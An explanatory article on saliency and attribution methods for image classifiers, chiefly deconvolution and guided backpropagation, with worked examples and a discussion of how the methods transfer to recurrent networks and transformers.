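# Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, and how attribution transfers from convolutional networks to recurrent networks and transformers

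## Attribution methods and the three kinds of network

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its role in one output of a neural network. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels and the output is usually a logit, the raw score for a class before scores are converted to probabilities. A saliency map displays the pixel scores as an image. Deconvolution (2013) and guided backpropagation (2014) are two early attribution methods that pass a signal backwards through a convolutional network, layer by layer, from one unit or logit to the pixels. Their saliency maps look much sharper than a map of the plain derivative, and researchers have since argued over how much of that sharpness comes from the network's decision and how much from the photograph. Both methods depend on components that recurrent networks and transformers mostly lack.

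### Two questions behind the pictures

People read these pictures as answers to two questions: what pattern a unit inside the network responds to, and which parts of a particular input produced a particular output. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses "attribution" only for the second question, and notes that the literature had sometimes also called attribution "feature visualization".

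Researchers often tackle the first question by building an image from scratch. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from an all-zero image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the score of one class, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting image represents the class as the network scores it, not any particular photograph. They also ranked the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on the score of a given class, which is attribution. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) call the first approach global and the second local. They point out that a prototype of a class is little help when a user wants to know which features of a borderline example counted for and against the class.

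Deconvolution falls between the two. Its pictures usually serve as evidence of what a unit responds to, but each one comes from a particular photograph. A sharp dog's face in a unit's picture might show the pattern that most strongly activates the unit, or it might mostly show the dog in the photograph.

### Convolution, ReLU and max-pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with a 3 × 3 image, whose rows are 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and a 2 × 2 kernel, whose rows are 0 1 and 2 3. At the top left the layer computes 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19. One step to the right gives 25, and the two lower positions give 37 and 43.

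That 2 × 2 grid of responses is a feature map. A real layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, and it adds a constant, the bias, to each. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, four in this example. The connections are also local, so the pixel in the bottom right corner, with value 8, has no effect on the 19. Outputs in deeper layers depend on more of the image. If a second layer with a 2 × 2 filter is added on top of the first, its single output depends on all nine pixels.

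The textbook's other example is an edge detector, a kernel with two weights, 1 and −1. On a row of pixels 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 (white is 1, black is 0), it gives 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0, with a 1 where white turns to black and a −1 where black turns to white. Most convolutional networks of the early 2010s then apply a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. In this example, the ReLU keeps the first edge and deletes the second. Max-pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. From the first pair of responses, 0 and 1, it keeps the 1. If the program also records that the 1 was in second place, the deconvolution literature calls that record a switch.

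### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a single state, a list of numbers, from step to step. In the simplest version, the new state is hₜ = g(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), where xₜ is the current element (such as a word), hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, W and U are weight matrices that stay the same at every step, b is a bias vector, and g is an activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent. The first word of a sentence can affect the final output only by way of every state in between. More complex recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that are computed from the input and multiply parts of the state to keep or erase them.

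A transformer processes all elements of its input at once. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) or an image into square patches, and represents each as a vector. In an attention layer, every token receives a weighted average of value vectors computed from the tokens: oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one for each i, and the layer computes them afresh for every input by comparing token i with token j. The layer therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Information can pass between patches in opposite corners of an image from the first layer on. A transformer also has normalisation layers, which usually subtract the mean of a vector's entries and divide by their standard deviation, and small fully connected networks that process each token separately.

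Those small networks rarely use ReLU in current models. They use smooth functions that multiply a value by a gate between 0 and 1:

- GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x
- SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For large positive x, GELU and SiLU are close to x, and for large negative x they are close to zero, much like ReLU. They differ from ReLU in between; at x = −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. GELU and SiLU units lack the clean division between on and off that ReLU units have.

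### The backward pass as a chain of local rules

Training a network requires the derivative of its output with respect to every weight, and the procedure that computes these derivatives can also compute the derivative with respect to every pixel. It works backwards from the output. Once the derivative of the output f with respect to each unit j of a layer is known, the chain rule gives it for each unit i in the layer below: ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ · wᵢⱼ · g′(zⱼ), where wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, zⱼ is the weighted sum entering unit j and g′ is the slope of its activation function. Each step uses only the derivatives, weights and slopes of the layer above. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes how software such as PyTorch makes use of this. The software records every operation of the forward pass as a node in a graph, and attaches to each node a function that turns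 the gradient at the operation's output into gradients at its inputs.

Three such rules cover nearly all of the backward pass in a convolutional network. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write a convolution as multiplication by a large matrix of mostly zeros, whose zeros represent the missing connections between distant pixels and units. The backward rule multiplies by the transpose of that matrix, so the signal returns along the same local connections. In the 3 × 3 example, a backward signal of 1 at the response of 19 reaches only the four pixels under the kernel, as 0, 1, 2 and 3. At a ReLU, as Simonyan and colleagues describe, the signal passes where the forward input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. At a max-pooling layer, the whole signal goes to the position that held the maximum.

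Backpropagation uses a separate rule for each type of layer, so one rule can be replaced without changing the others. This is called modified backpropagation, and the backward signal it produces may no longer be the derivative of the output. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both change the rule for ReLU and keep the rules for convolution and pooling.

### The plain gradient map and gradient times input

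If the rules of backpropagation are left unchanged, the signal that reaches the pixels is the true gradient. Simonyan and colleagues justified using it as a map by starting from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, they drew the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels.

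These maps carry information about where objects are. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used them to start a colour-based segmentation, then drew boxes around the results. Its entry in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge had 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner, with a network that had never been trained on boxes. The result was partly due to the segmentation step, which extended the map from the most discriminative pixels to the rest of the object.

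The maps are also noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. Gradients can also miss important features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature may change a prediction a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the network's response has levelled off.

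Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. For example, let f = 3x₁ + x₂ be a linear score, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, so that f = 8.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 1 | 5 | |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The gradient ranks x₁ first, because a small change to x₁ moves the score three times as far as the same change to x₂. Gradient times input ranks x₂ first, because x₂ supplies 5 of the 8 points. The rankings can differ without contradiction because the gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient times input divides up the score. In images, gradient times input always gives a pixel with the value zero an attribution of zero, however sensitive the network is to that pixel. Multiplying by the input also adds the image's own brightness pattern to the map, which makes the map look more like the photograph for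 reasons unrelated to the network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, made the division of the score the starting point. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output score and hands it down, each unit splitting what it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If unit j holds relevance Rⱼ, input i receives

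Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j, bias included. An input that feeds several units adds up what it gets from each.

Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, which sum to 4. If the layers above have assigned this neuron a relevance of 2, the first input gets 6/4 × 2 = 3 and the second gets −2/4 × 2 = −1. The second score should be negative because the second input lowered the neuron's output.

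The two scores add up to the 2 that came in. This property is called conservation. The relevance in every layer sums to the same total, which is the output being explained. Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP conserves relevance by construction, but Bach and colleagues gave formulas that qualify this. If the neuron above has a bias of 1, zⱼ becomes 5, the inputs get 2.4 and −0.8, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.4. Programs also lose some relevance by adding a small stabiliser ε to the denominator. They add it because the division gives very large scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 6 and −5.9 sum to 0.1, so the inputs get 60 and −59 times the relevance. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers fall to 30 and −29.5, and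 half of the relevance is lost.

Conservation is a weak requirement on its own, as Bach and colleagues stressed with a counterexample. Splitting the neuron's relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, 6 and 2, gives the inputs 1.5 and 0.5. The total is still 2, but the input that lowered the neuron's value now has a positive score. Lee and Millan Arias nevertheless suggest this kind of split for plain additions in their own version of LRP, because they want relevance to follow the magnitude of each term. Two versions of LRP can therefore both conserve relevance but give the same input scores of opposite sign.

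LRP turns out to be closer to the gradient than its derivation suggests. As *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes the usual practice, relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, and only the weighted layers redistribute it. Now write each unit's relevance as its activation times some factor c. For an active ReLU unit the activation equals zⱼ, so the zⱼ in the denominator cancels, and what remains is cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ over the active units. That is the ordinary gradient rule. At the pixels the basic LRP rule therefore gives exactly gradient times input, an equivalence that *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) states for networks whose only activations are ReLUs. It follows that gradient times input conserves in any such network without biases. (Sarpong and Commey allow this only for linear functions, which is too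 strict.)

The GELU activation is zⱼ · Φ(zⱼ), so cancellation leaves the gate Φ(zⱼ). This differs from the slope of GELU, so the two methods give different maps. Attention and normalisation are a bigger problem for conservation, because they multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another.

Most recent vision and language models use attention, smooth activations or both, and even some purely convolutional networks have dropped ReLU. EfficientNet, for example, uses SiLU. A method that consists only of a special rule for ReLU has no effect in a network without ReLU. Researchers have responded partly by tailoring methods to architectures. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) list four recent examples, three of them for transformers, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their own method uses the unmodified gradient, so they could run it on eleven convolutional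 and transformer networks without rewriting any backward rule.

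## How deconvolution projects a unit's activity back to the pixels

Deconvolution suits convolutional networks because it was developed from one, the deconvolutional network. Zeiler, Fergus and their colleagues first built that network to learn features from unlabelled photographs, and later used it to inspect a trained classifier.

### From learning features to probing a classifier

An ordinary convolutional network starts from an image and computes feature maps. In *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010), Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues reversed the direction. Their model starts from feature maps, convolves each one with a learned filter, and adds up the results to produce an image. To find the feature maps for a given photograph, a program has to search for maps that would produce it. Many sets of maps would do, so the authors preferred sets that consist mostly of zeros. They minimised

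(λ/2) · ‖Σₖ zₖ ∗ fₖ − y‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|

where y is the photograph, zₖ are the feature maps, fₖ are the filters and ∗ stands for convolution. The first term measures how far the result is from the photograph, the second adds up the sizes of all entries in the maps, and λ sets the balance between them. From unlabelled pictures of fruit and vegetables or of city scenes, the model learned edges in its first layer, corners and T-junctions in its second, and boxes and groups of parallel lines in its third. It had no pooling.

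Pooling and switches came a year later. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, put a max-pooling step between layers and recorded the position of each maximum. With those switches fixed, the route from the feature maps z of layer l down to the pixels is a chain of simple operations:

ŷ = F₁ U₁ F₂ U₂ … Fₗ zₗ

Each F convolves with the filters of one layer, and each U is an unpooling step that returns values to their recorded positions. The chain is linear, so the contributions of separate activations add up.

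Zeiler and colleagues had already made pictures this way, by taking each feature map's largest activation in the training set and projecting it to the pixels. A single fourth-layer feature map gave quite different pictures for different photographs, because each photograph had its own switches. They also tried replacing the switches. Spreading each value evenly over its pooling window blurred the reconstructions, and always placing it at the centre made shapes jitter. Both changes lowered recognition accuracy.

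In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept the earlier models' method of projecting feature maps back to the pixels, but did not use it for learning. They applied it to a convolutional network that they had already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In the earlier models, the search adjusted the feature maps until their combined projection matched the photograph. A classifier's training includes no such step, so there is no reconstruction error to check its projections against.

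### From one activation to a picture

The classifier had five convolutional layers, then two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, then an output for each of 1,000 classes. To make a picture of one activation in it, a program does the following:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record the switches at every max-pooling layer.
2. Choose one activation in one layer and set all others in that layer to zero.
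3. Unpool, by putting each value back at its recorded position and filling the rest with zeros.
4. Rectify, by turning negative values into zero.
5. Filter, using the transposed versions of the layer's own filters.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 through the layers below until the signal reaches the pixels. Layers without pooling skip step 3.

For example, a row of five pixels might have brightnesses 11, 10, 5, 3 and 0, and the filter might be the edge detector with weights 1 and −1. Each response is then a pixel minus its right-hand neighbour, which gives the feature map (1, 5, 2, 3). The forward ReLU leaves these positive values unchanged. Max-pooling in pairs keeps (5, 3), and the switches record their positions, 2 and 4.

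Suppose the signal (7, 0) comes back from the layer above. Unpooling turns it into (0, 7, 0, 0), and rectification leaves it unchanged. The filter computed the response at position 2 from pixels 2 and 3 with weights 1 and −1, so the transposed filter sends 7 to pixel 2 and −7 to pixel 3. The result is (0, 7, −7, 0, 0), a light pixel followed by a dark one, where brightness in the original row drops most steeply.

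The position of that edge comes from the photograph. If the second pixel is 6 instead of 10, the responses become (5, 1, 2, 3). Pooling still gives (5, 3), so every higher layer receives the same numbers as before. But the first switch now points to position 1, so the same returning signal produces (7, −7, 0, 0, 0).

Rectification changes the returning signal only when it has negative entries. If (7, −4) comes back in the first example, unpooling gives (0, 7, 0, −4) and rectification deletes the −4. (The gradient would keep it, because the forward response at position 4 was positive.) Zeiler and Fergus rectified the signal because a ReLU network's feature maps never contain negative values, so a reconstruction of them should not either. In the version published in 2014, they added that they had also tried deleting the signal wherever the forward ReLU had been off, and that this made the pictures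 much less clear. They therefore chose their rule partly because it gave clearer pictures, which are not necessarily more accurate.

The backward path also omits contrast normalisation, which rescales the classifier's responses across feature maps after some layers. Apart from this and the ReLU rule, the procedure matches ordinary backpropagation from a single unit, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out.

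### Transposed convolution is not an inverse

In mathematics and signal processing, deconvolution means undoing a convolution. Given a blurred photograph and the blur that produced it, Wiener deconvolution estimates the sharp original. The 2010 model was named in roughly this sense, since it searched for feature maps that would reproduce the image. The 2013 probe instead multiplies by the transpose of the convolution matrix, as backpropagation does. In two dimensions, this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and convolving again.

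For the row of five pixels, an inverse would take the responses (1, 5, 2, 3) and return the pixels 11, 10, 5, 3, 0, or at least pixels with the same differences. The transpose gives (1, 4, −3, 1, −3), whose differences are −3, 7, −4 and 4. Dumoulin and Visin advise against calling the operation "deconvolution" for this reason. The confusion has lasted. *Reverse Convolution and Its Applications to Image Restoration* (2025) still points out that transposed convolution does not reverse convolution, and notes that common software such as PyTorch has no built-in operation that does.

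Zeiler and Fergus described the step as an approximate inversion. Max-pooling discards all but the largest value in each region, and unpooling fills the places of the discarded values with zeros. For convolution, the quality of the approximation depends on the filters, and a projection can have strong light and dark edges where the photograph has only a faint one.

### Pictures from layer 2 to layer 5

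Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected feature maps in layers 2 to 5 and found each map's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They projected each activation back to the pixels separately and printed the results beside the matching patches of the photographs. They used nine pictures instead of one to show how much a pattern could vary and still activate the feature map.

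The content became more complex with depth. To test this without relying on the visualizations, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's features and measured its accuracy on Caltech-256, a separate photo dataset with 256 categories. The table shows the content and accuracy side by side.

| Layer | What the projections contained | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not projected (the filters act directly on pixels) | 24.6% |
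| 2 | Corners, combinations of edges and colours | 39.6% |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh patterns, and text | 46.0% |
| 4 | Parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs | 51.3% |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | 65.6% |
| 7 | Not projected (fully connected) | 71.7% |

The rise in accuracy is consistent with the claim that later layers carry more information about categories, but it doesn't show whether a particular feature map in layer 4 responds to dogs' faces.

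In the 2013 version, Zeiler and Fergus also tested invariance, meaning how little a layer's features change when the image is transformed. They shifted, rotated and rescaled five photographs and measured how much the features changed. Small transformations had a dramatic effect in layer 1 and a much smaller one in layer 7. This fits the pictures, in which the nine examples for a feature map vary more in higher layers. The classifier's output was stable under shifts and rescaling, but generally not under rotation.

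The best-known example is a layer 5 feature map whose nine photographs seemed to have little in common. The projections showed the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it. Someone looking only at the photographs would probably have guessed wrongly what the feature map responded to, or had no guess. The example is also good evidence that a projection does more than copy the photograph, since pooling recorded switches for the foreground objects too and the projections mostly omitted them. However, this example was chosen from many and judged by eye.

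Zeiler and Fergus also noticed that the projections exaggerated some parts of the image, such as the eyes and noses of dogs, and took these to be parts that help tell classes apart. But each projection starts from a feature map in the middle of the network and doesn't use the class scores. Any link to the classes is indirect. The network was trained to classify, so its intermediate features should be useful for that.

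Zeiler and Fergus repeated the projections at eight points during training, between the first and the 64th pass through the data. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Sometimes a projection changed abruptly, which they traced to a different photograph producing the strongest activation. A reader who saw only the projections might mistake such a jump for a sudden change in what the feature map had learned.

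### Finding a fault in the 2012 ImageNet winner

Zeiler and Fergus used these pictures to find problems in AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet classification contest by almost ten percentage points. AlexNet's first-layer filters measured 11 × 11 pixels and moved across the image in steps, or strides, of four pixels. The filters contained very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the large stride for aliasing artefacts in the second-layer projections. These are false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail.

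They cut the filters to 7 × 7 and the stride to 2, and the artefacts disappeared from the second-layer pictures. Validation error also fell, from 40.5% for their own copy of AlexNet to 38.4% for the revised network. The share of images for which the right class was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

This is stronger support than a picture that looks sensible, because the projections led to a change that reduced errors on photographs outside the training set. It is less clear how much of the improvement to credit to the diagnosis, because the authors changed filter size and stride together, and the revised network also had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had split them between two graphics cards. Also, only the aliasing needed deconvolution to detect, since first-layer filters act on pixels and can be displayed directly.

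The approach became a standard example of how such pictures can be useful. The survey *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) adds that blank grey pictures in the first layer point to "dead" filters, which never respond, possibly because the learning rate is too high or the starting weights are poor. According to the survey, noisy pictures may mean that training stopped too early or that the network is overfitting.

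### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections with a second method, occlusion. They moved a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position, recording a score. The score can be the probability of a class or the activity of a unit or feature map. If f(x) is the score for the original photograph and f(xₚ) is the score with the square at position p, then f(x) − f(xₚ) measures how much the covered region mattered. The differences at all positions form a coarse map.

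Occlusion involves no backward pass, so it works on any network that accepts an altered image. For this reason, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, class it as a black-box method and deconvolution as a white-box one. The square itself can distort the result, because convolutional networks respond strongly to edges and a plain grey square adds four. Grün and colleagues found that the square's colour affected the result, and their software can fill the square with random pixel values instead.

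The published check covered three photographs. For each, it projected the layer-5 feature map with the strongest response and compared the resulting picture with the map's activity as the square moved.

- In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature map picked out the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the feature map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face covered and the ball visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball".
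- In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel.
- In a photograph of an Afghan hound with several other objects, the strongest feature map picked out faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

Activity in the feature map fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection corresponds to the structure that activates the feature map, and that the result validated their other projections.

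The results support the first half of that conclusion for the location of the region, but not for the detail inside it. A grey square hides many pixels at once, so the activity would drop whether the feature map responded to the dog's eyes, the outline of its head or the texture of its fur. A crop of the photograph around the face would pass the same test. Extending the result from three feature maps to all the others is also a large step.

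In the second and third photographs, the strongest feature map and the classification depended on different parts of the image, so the projection would have been misleading as an explanation of the classification. A projection starts from only one of the many activations that the classification depends on. Zeiler and Fergus listed this as a general shortcoming of their method.

They also used masks to test whether the network matches parts of one dog with the same parts of another. In the 2013 version, they used five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye in each, then the right eye, the nose, and random places. For each mask, they recorded which features rose and which fell, and counted how often the direction of change differed between two dogs. In layer 5, this disagreement score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against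 0.107 for random places. In layer 7, all four scores were between 0.068 and 0.073, too close to distinguish. The layer-5 result suggests that the network matches parts to some extent, but because all the dogs faced the camera, their eyes may simply have been in similar places in the frame.

### What the method requires from a network

The transpose of a weight matrix can carry a signal back through any layer that multiplies by that matrix, including a fully connected layer. But a fully connected layer's connections aren't local, so one step back through it can spread the signal over the whole grid.

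Zeiler and Fergus projected only from convolutional layers, leaving out the two fully connected layers that hold most of the network's weights. Those layers may matter less than their size suggests. When they removed both from their copy of AlexNet and retrained it, the top-5 error rose from 18.1% to 22.4%. Removing two of the middle convolutional layers had a similar effect, and removing all four raised the error to 50.1%.

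The argument for rectification assumes that activations are never negative, so it doesn't apply to GELU or SiLU. The input doesn't have to be an image. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) describes the same sequence of unpooling, rectifying and filtering for a convolutional network that takes recordings of the brain's electrical activity as input.

Unpooling is the most restrictive step, because it needs max-pooling layers to supply the switches. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) showed that a network can classify images well without max-pooling. It replaced max-pooling with convolutions of stride 2, and the resulting network had an ImageNet error of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%, with about a sixth of the weights.

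Springenberg and colleagues' network has no switches to record, so it can be used to test what switches contribute. Deconvolution in this network needs no photograph, because a program can activate one unit and project its activity straight back to the pixels. This produced recognisable patterns for the first three layers, but no sharp or recognisable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attributed the difference to invariance. A unit in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, which a single picture can represent. Units in higher layers respond to many arrangements of the same parts, so no single picture can represent them, and a photograph is needed to supply a particular arrangement.

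## How guided backpropagation changes the gradient at each ReLU

Deconvolution differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU, as Simonyan and colleagues showed by comparing the two methods for each layer type. Guided backpropagation applies both methods' ReLU rules at once.

### Deconvolution and backpropagation, layer by layer

Let f be the activity of the unit under study, Xₙ the input to layer n, and Rₙ the signal that deconvolution propagates back to Xₙ.

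In a convolutional layer with kernel Kₙ, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂Xₙ = ∂f/∂Xₙ₊₁ ∗ K̂ₙ

where K̂ₙ is the kernel flipped vertically and horizontally. Deconvolution computes Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ ∗ K̂ₙ, which is the same operation.

In a max-pooling layer, the derivative sends the whole signal to the position of the maximum, which is the position that a switch records.

At a ReLU the formulas differ:

- Backpropagation: ∂f/∂Xₙ = ∂f/∂Xₙ₊₁ · 1[Xₙ > 0]
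- Deconvolution: Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ · 1[Rₙ₊₁ > 0]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Backpropagation passes the signal back through a ReLU where the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass, while deconvolution passes it back where the signal itself is positive.

The starting values also differ: deconvolution starts with the unit's activation, and backpropagation starts with 1. This only affects the picture's brightness. Every step of deconvolution is either a weighted sum or a test of sign, so doubling the starting value doubles every pixel.

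Simonyan and colleagues concluded that the gradient is more general than deconvolution because it can start from any unit, including a class score in the last fully connected layer. But the comparison also shows that deconvolution can start from a class score if we run ordinary backpropagation and use deconvolution's rule at each ReLU. Current software implements deconvolution this way.

### Three rules and one example

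Write z for the value that enters a ReLU on the forward pass and s for the signal that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass. The signal passed down is then

- s · 1[z > 0] for the gradient,
- s · 1[s > 0] for deconvolution,
- s · 1[z > 0] · 1[s > 0] for guided backpropagation.

Here are the three rules applied to four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
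| Forward value z | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above s | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active and pulled the output down, and only the gradient keeps its signal. Unit 2 was off. Its positive signal means the output would rise if the unit became active, but a small change to z would leave it off, so the true derivative is zero. Deconvolution still passes down the signal of 4. All three rules keep the signal at unit 3, which was active and pushed the output up, and all three set the signal at unit 4 to zero.

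Grün and colleagues distinguish the methods by where their information comes from. The gradient uses the forward activations, which depend on the layers below and the image. Deconvolution uses the signal from the layers above, and guided backpropagation uses both. Deconvolution therefore ignores whether a ReLU was on in the forward pass, as unit 2 shows, but some accounts miss this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) explains a weakness of both modified methods by saying that they pass a signal only through ReLUs that were on, and Sarpong and Commey describe both as adding a sign test to the ordinary rule. These descriptions are right for guided backpropagation but not for deconvolution.

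A proof in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) writes the guided rule another way, passing s down only where the product a · s is positive, with a being the ReLU's output. Since a is never negative, the product is positive exactly when z and s are both positive. In the example, the outputs are (2, 0, 3, 0) and the products are (−2, 0, 6, 0), so the rule keeps only unit 3. Guided backpropagation thus applies something like gradient times input at every hidden layer, but only to decide which units to keep, and it passes down s rather than a · s.

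### Evidence that the rules delete

Springenberg and colleagues introduced the guided rule to stop negative signals from flowing back, because these come from units that lower the activity of the unit under study. This is reasonable for showing what excites a unit, but harder to justify for explaining a classifier's score for a class, which also depends on the evidence against that class.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives a small network in which this evidence disappears completely:

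f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ fixed at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is −1 between those values. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation assign x₂ an attribution of zero at every input, because the signal propagated back to ReLU(x₂) is never positive.

The rules can also delete evidence in favour of an output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), and output y = 1 − h. If i₁ = 0.2 and i₂ = 0.3, then h = 0.5 and y = 0.5, and raising either input raises y by the same amount, so the gradient is 1 for both inputs. But the inputs raise y by lowering h, so the signal at h is −1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation set this negative signal to zero, and both inputs get zero.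 In an image classifier, stripes might raise the score for "zebra" partly by suppressing a unit that responds to plain brown coats. Guided backpropagation would leave that path out of its saliency map.

Shrikumar and colleagues use the same network to show a failure that the plain gradient shares. At i₁ = i₂ = 1 the hidden unit is off, so a small change to either input doesn't change y. All three methods give both inputs a score of zero, although y is 1 here and 0 when both inputs are 0. *Axiomatic Attribution* calls the requirement that fails here "sensitivity": a feature should get a nonzero score if an input and a reference input differ only in that feature and lead to different outputs.

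The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) concludes that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation is suitable for features that count against a prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues say only that the methods can miss such inputs, which is more accurate. Both rules act only at ReLUs, and there is no ReLU between the pixels and the first convolution, so a pixel can still get a negative score. For example, if f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ > x₂, guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of −1, the same as the gradient.

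This is why guided maps of photographs contain negative values. A negative value means that brightening the pixel would weaken first-layer units whose signal survived all the deletions above. Often the pixel is just on the dark side of an edge, like the −7 in the earlier row of five pixels, but readers can easily mistake the negative value for evidence against the class.

### Pictures from a network without pooling

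Springenberg and colleagues introduced the guided rule because deconvolution had failed on the higher layers of their twelve-layer network, which had no max-pooling. Visualizing those layers requires information from a particular input image. Without max-pooling switches, the only record of that image on the backward path was which ReLUs had been active, and deconvolution does not use that information.

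The rules suggest why switches had masked the problem. Suppose max-pooling comes directly after a ReLU. Unpooling sends each value to the position of the largest response in its window, and that response is positive unless the whole window is zero. The signal therefore almost always reaches a unit that was on, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation agree at that layer except in windows with no activity. Without pooling, deconvolution can send signal to any number of units that were off, and the filters below then produce patterns that would activate those units but were not in the photograph. Springenberg and colleagues similarly said that the pattern of ReLU activations in a sense substitutes for the switches.

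The forward test alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Zeiler and Fergus got unclear pictures with it. Springenberg and colleagues applied both tests and got sharp pictures from the middle and upper layers. For individual filters in layers 6 and 9, they showed pictures from the ten image patches that activated each filter most strongly. For the last convolutional layer and the layer just before the class probabilities, they projected the largest activation in each photograph.

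This network had no switches for deconvolution to use, so comparing it with guided backpropagation would have been unfair. The strides of the trained network were therefore replaced with 2 × 2 max-pooling, and the switches were recorded. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches. Deconvolution failed completely without them, and even with them its images were worse than those from guided backpropagation.

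Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that this test was flawed because the network had been trained without pooling. A convolution with stride 2 keeps the response from the same corner of each 2 × 2 block. With pooling inserted, the next layer received the largest of the four responses instead, so its inputs were usually larger than those it had been trained on. As a control, they repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, a network close to AlexNet that was trained with max-pooling, starting from the largest activation in its last layer. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures, so the late insertion of pooling is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

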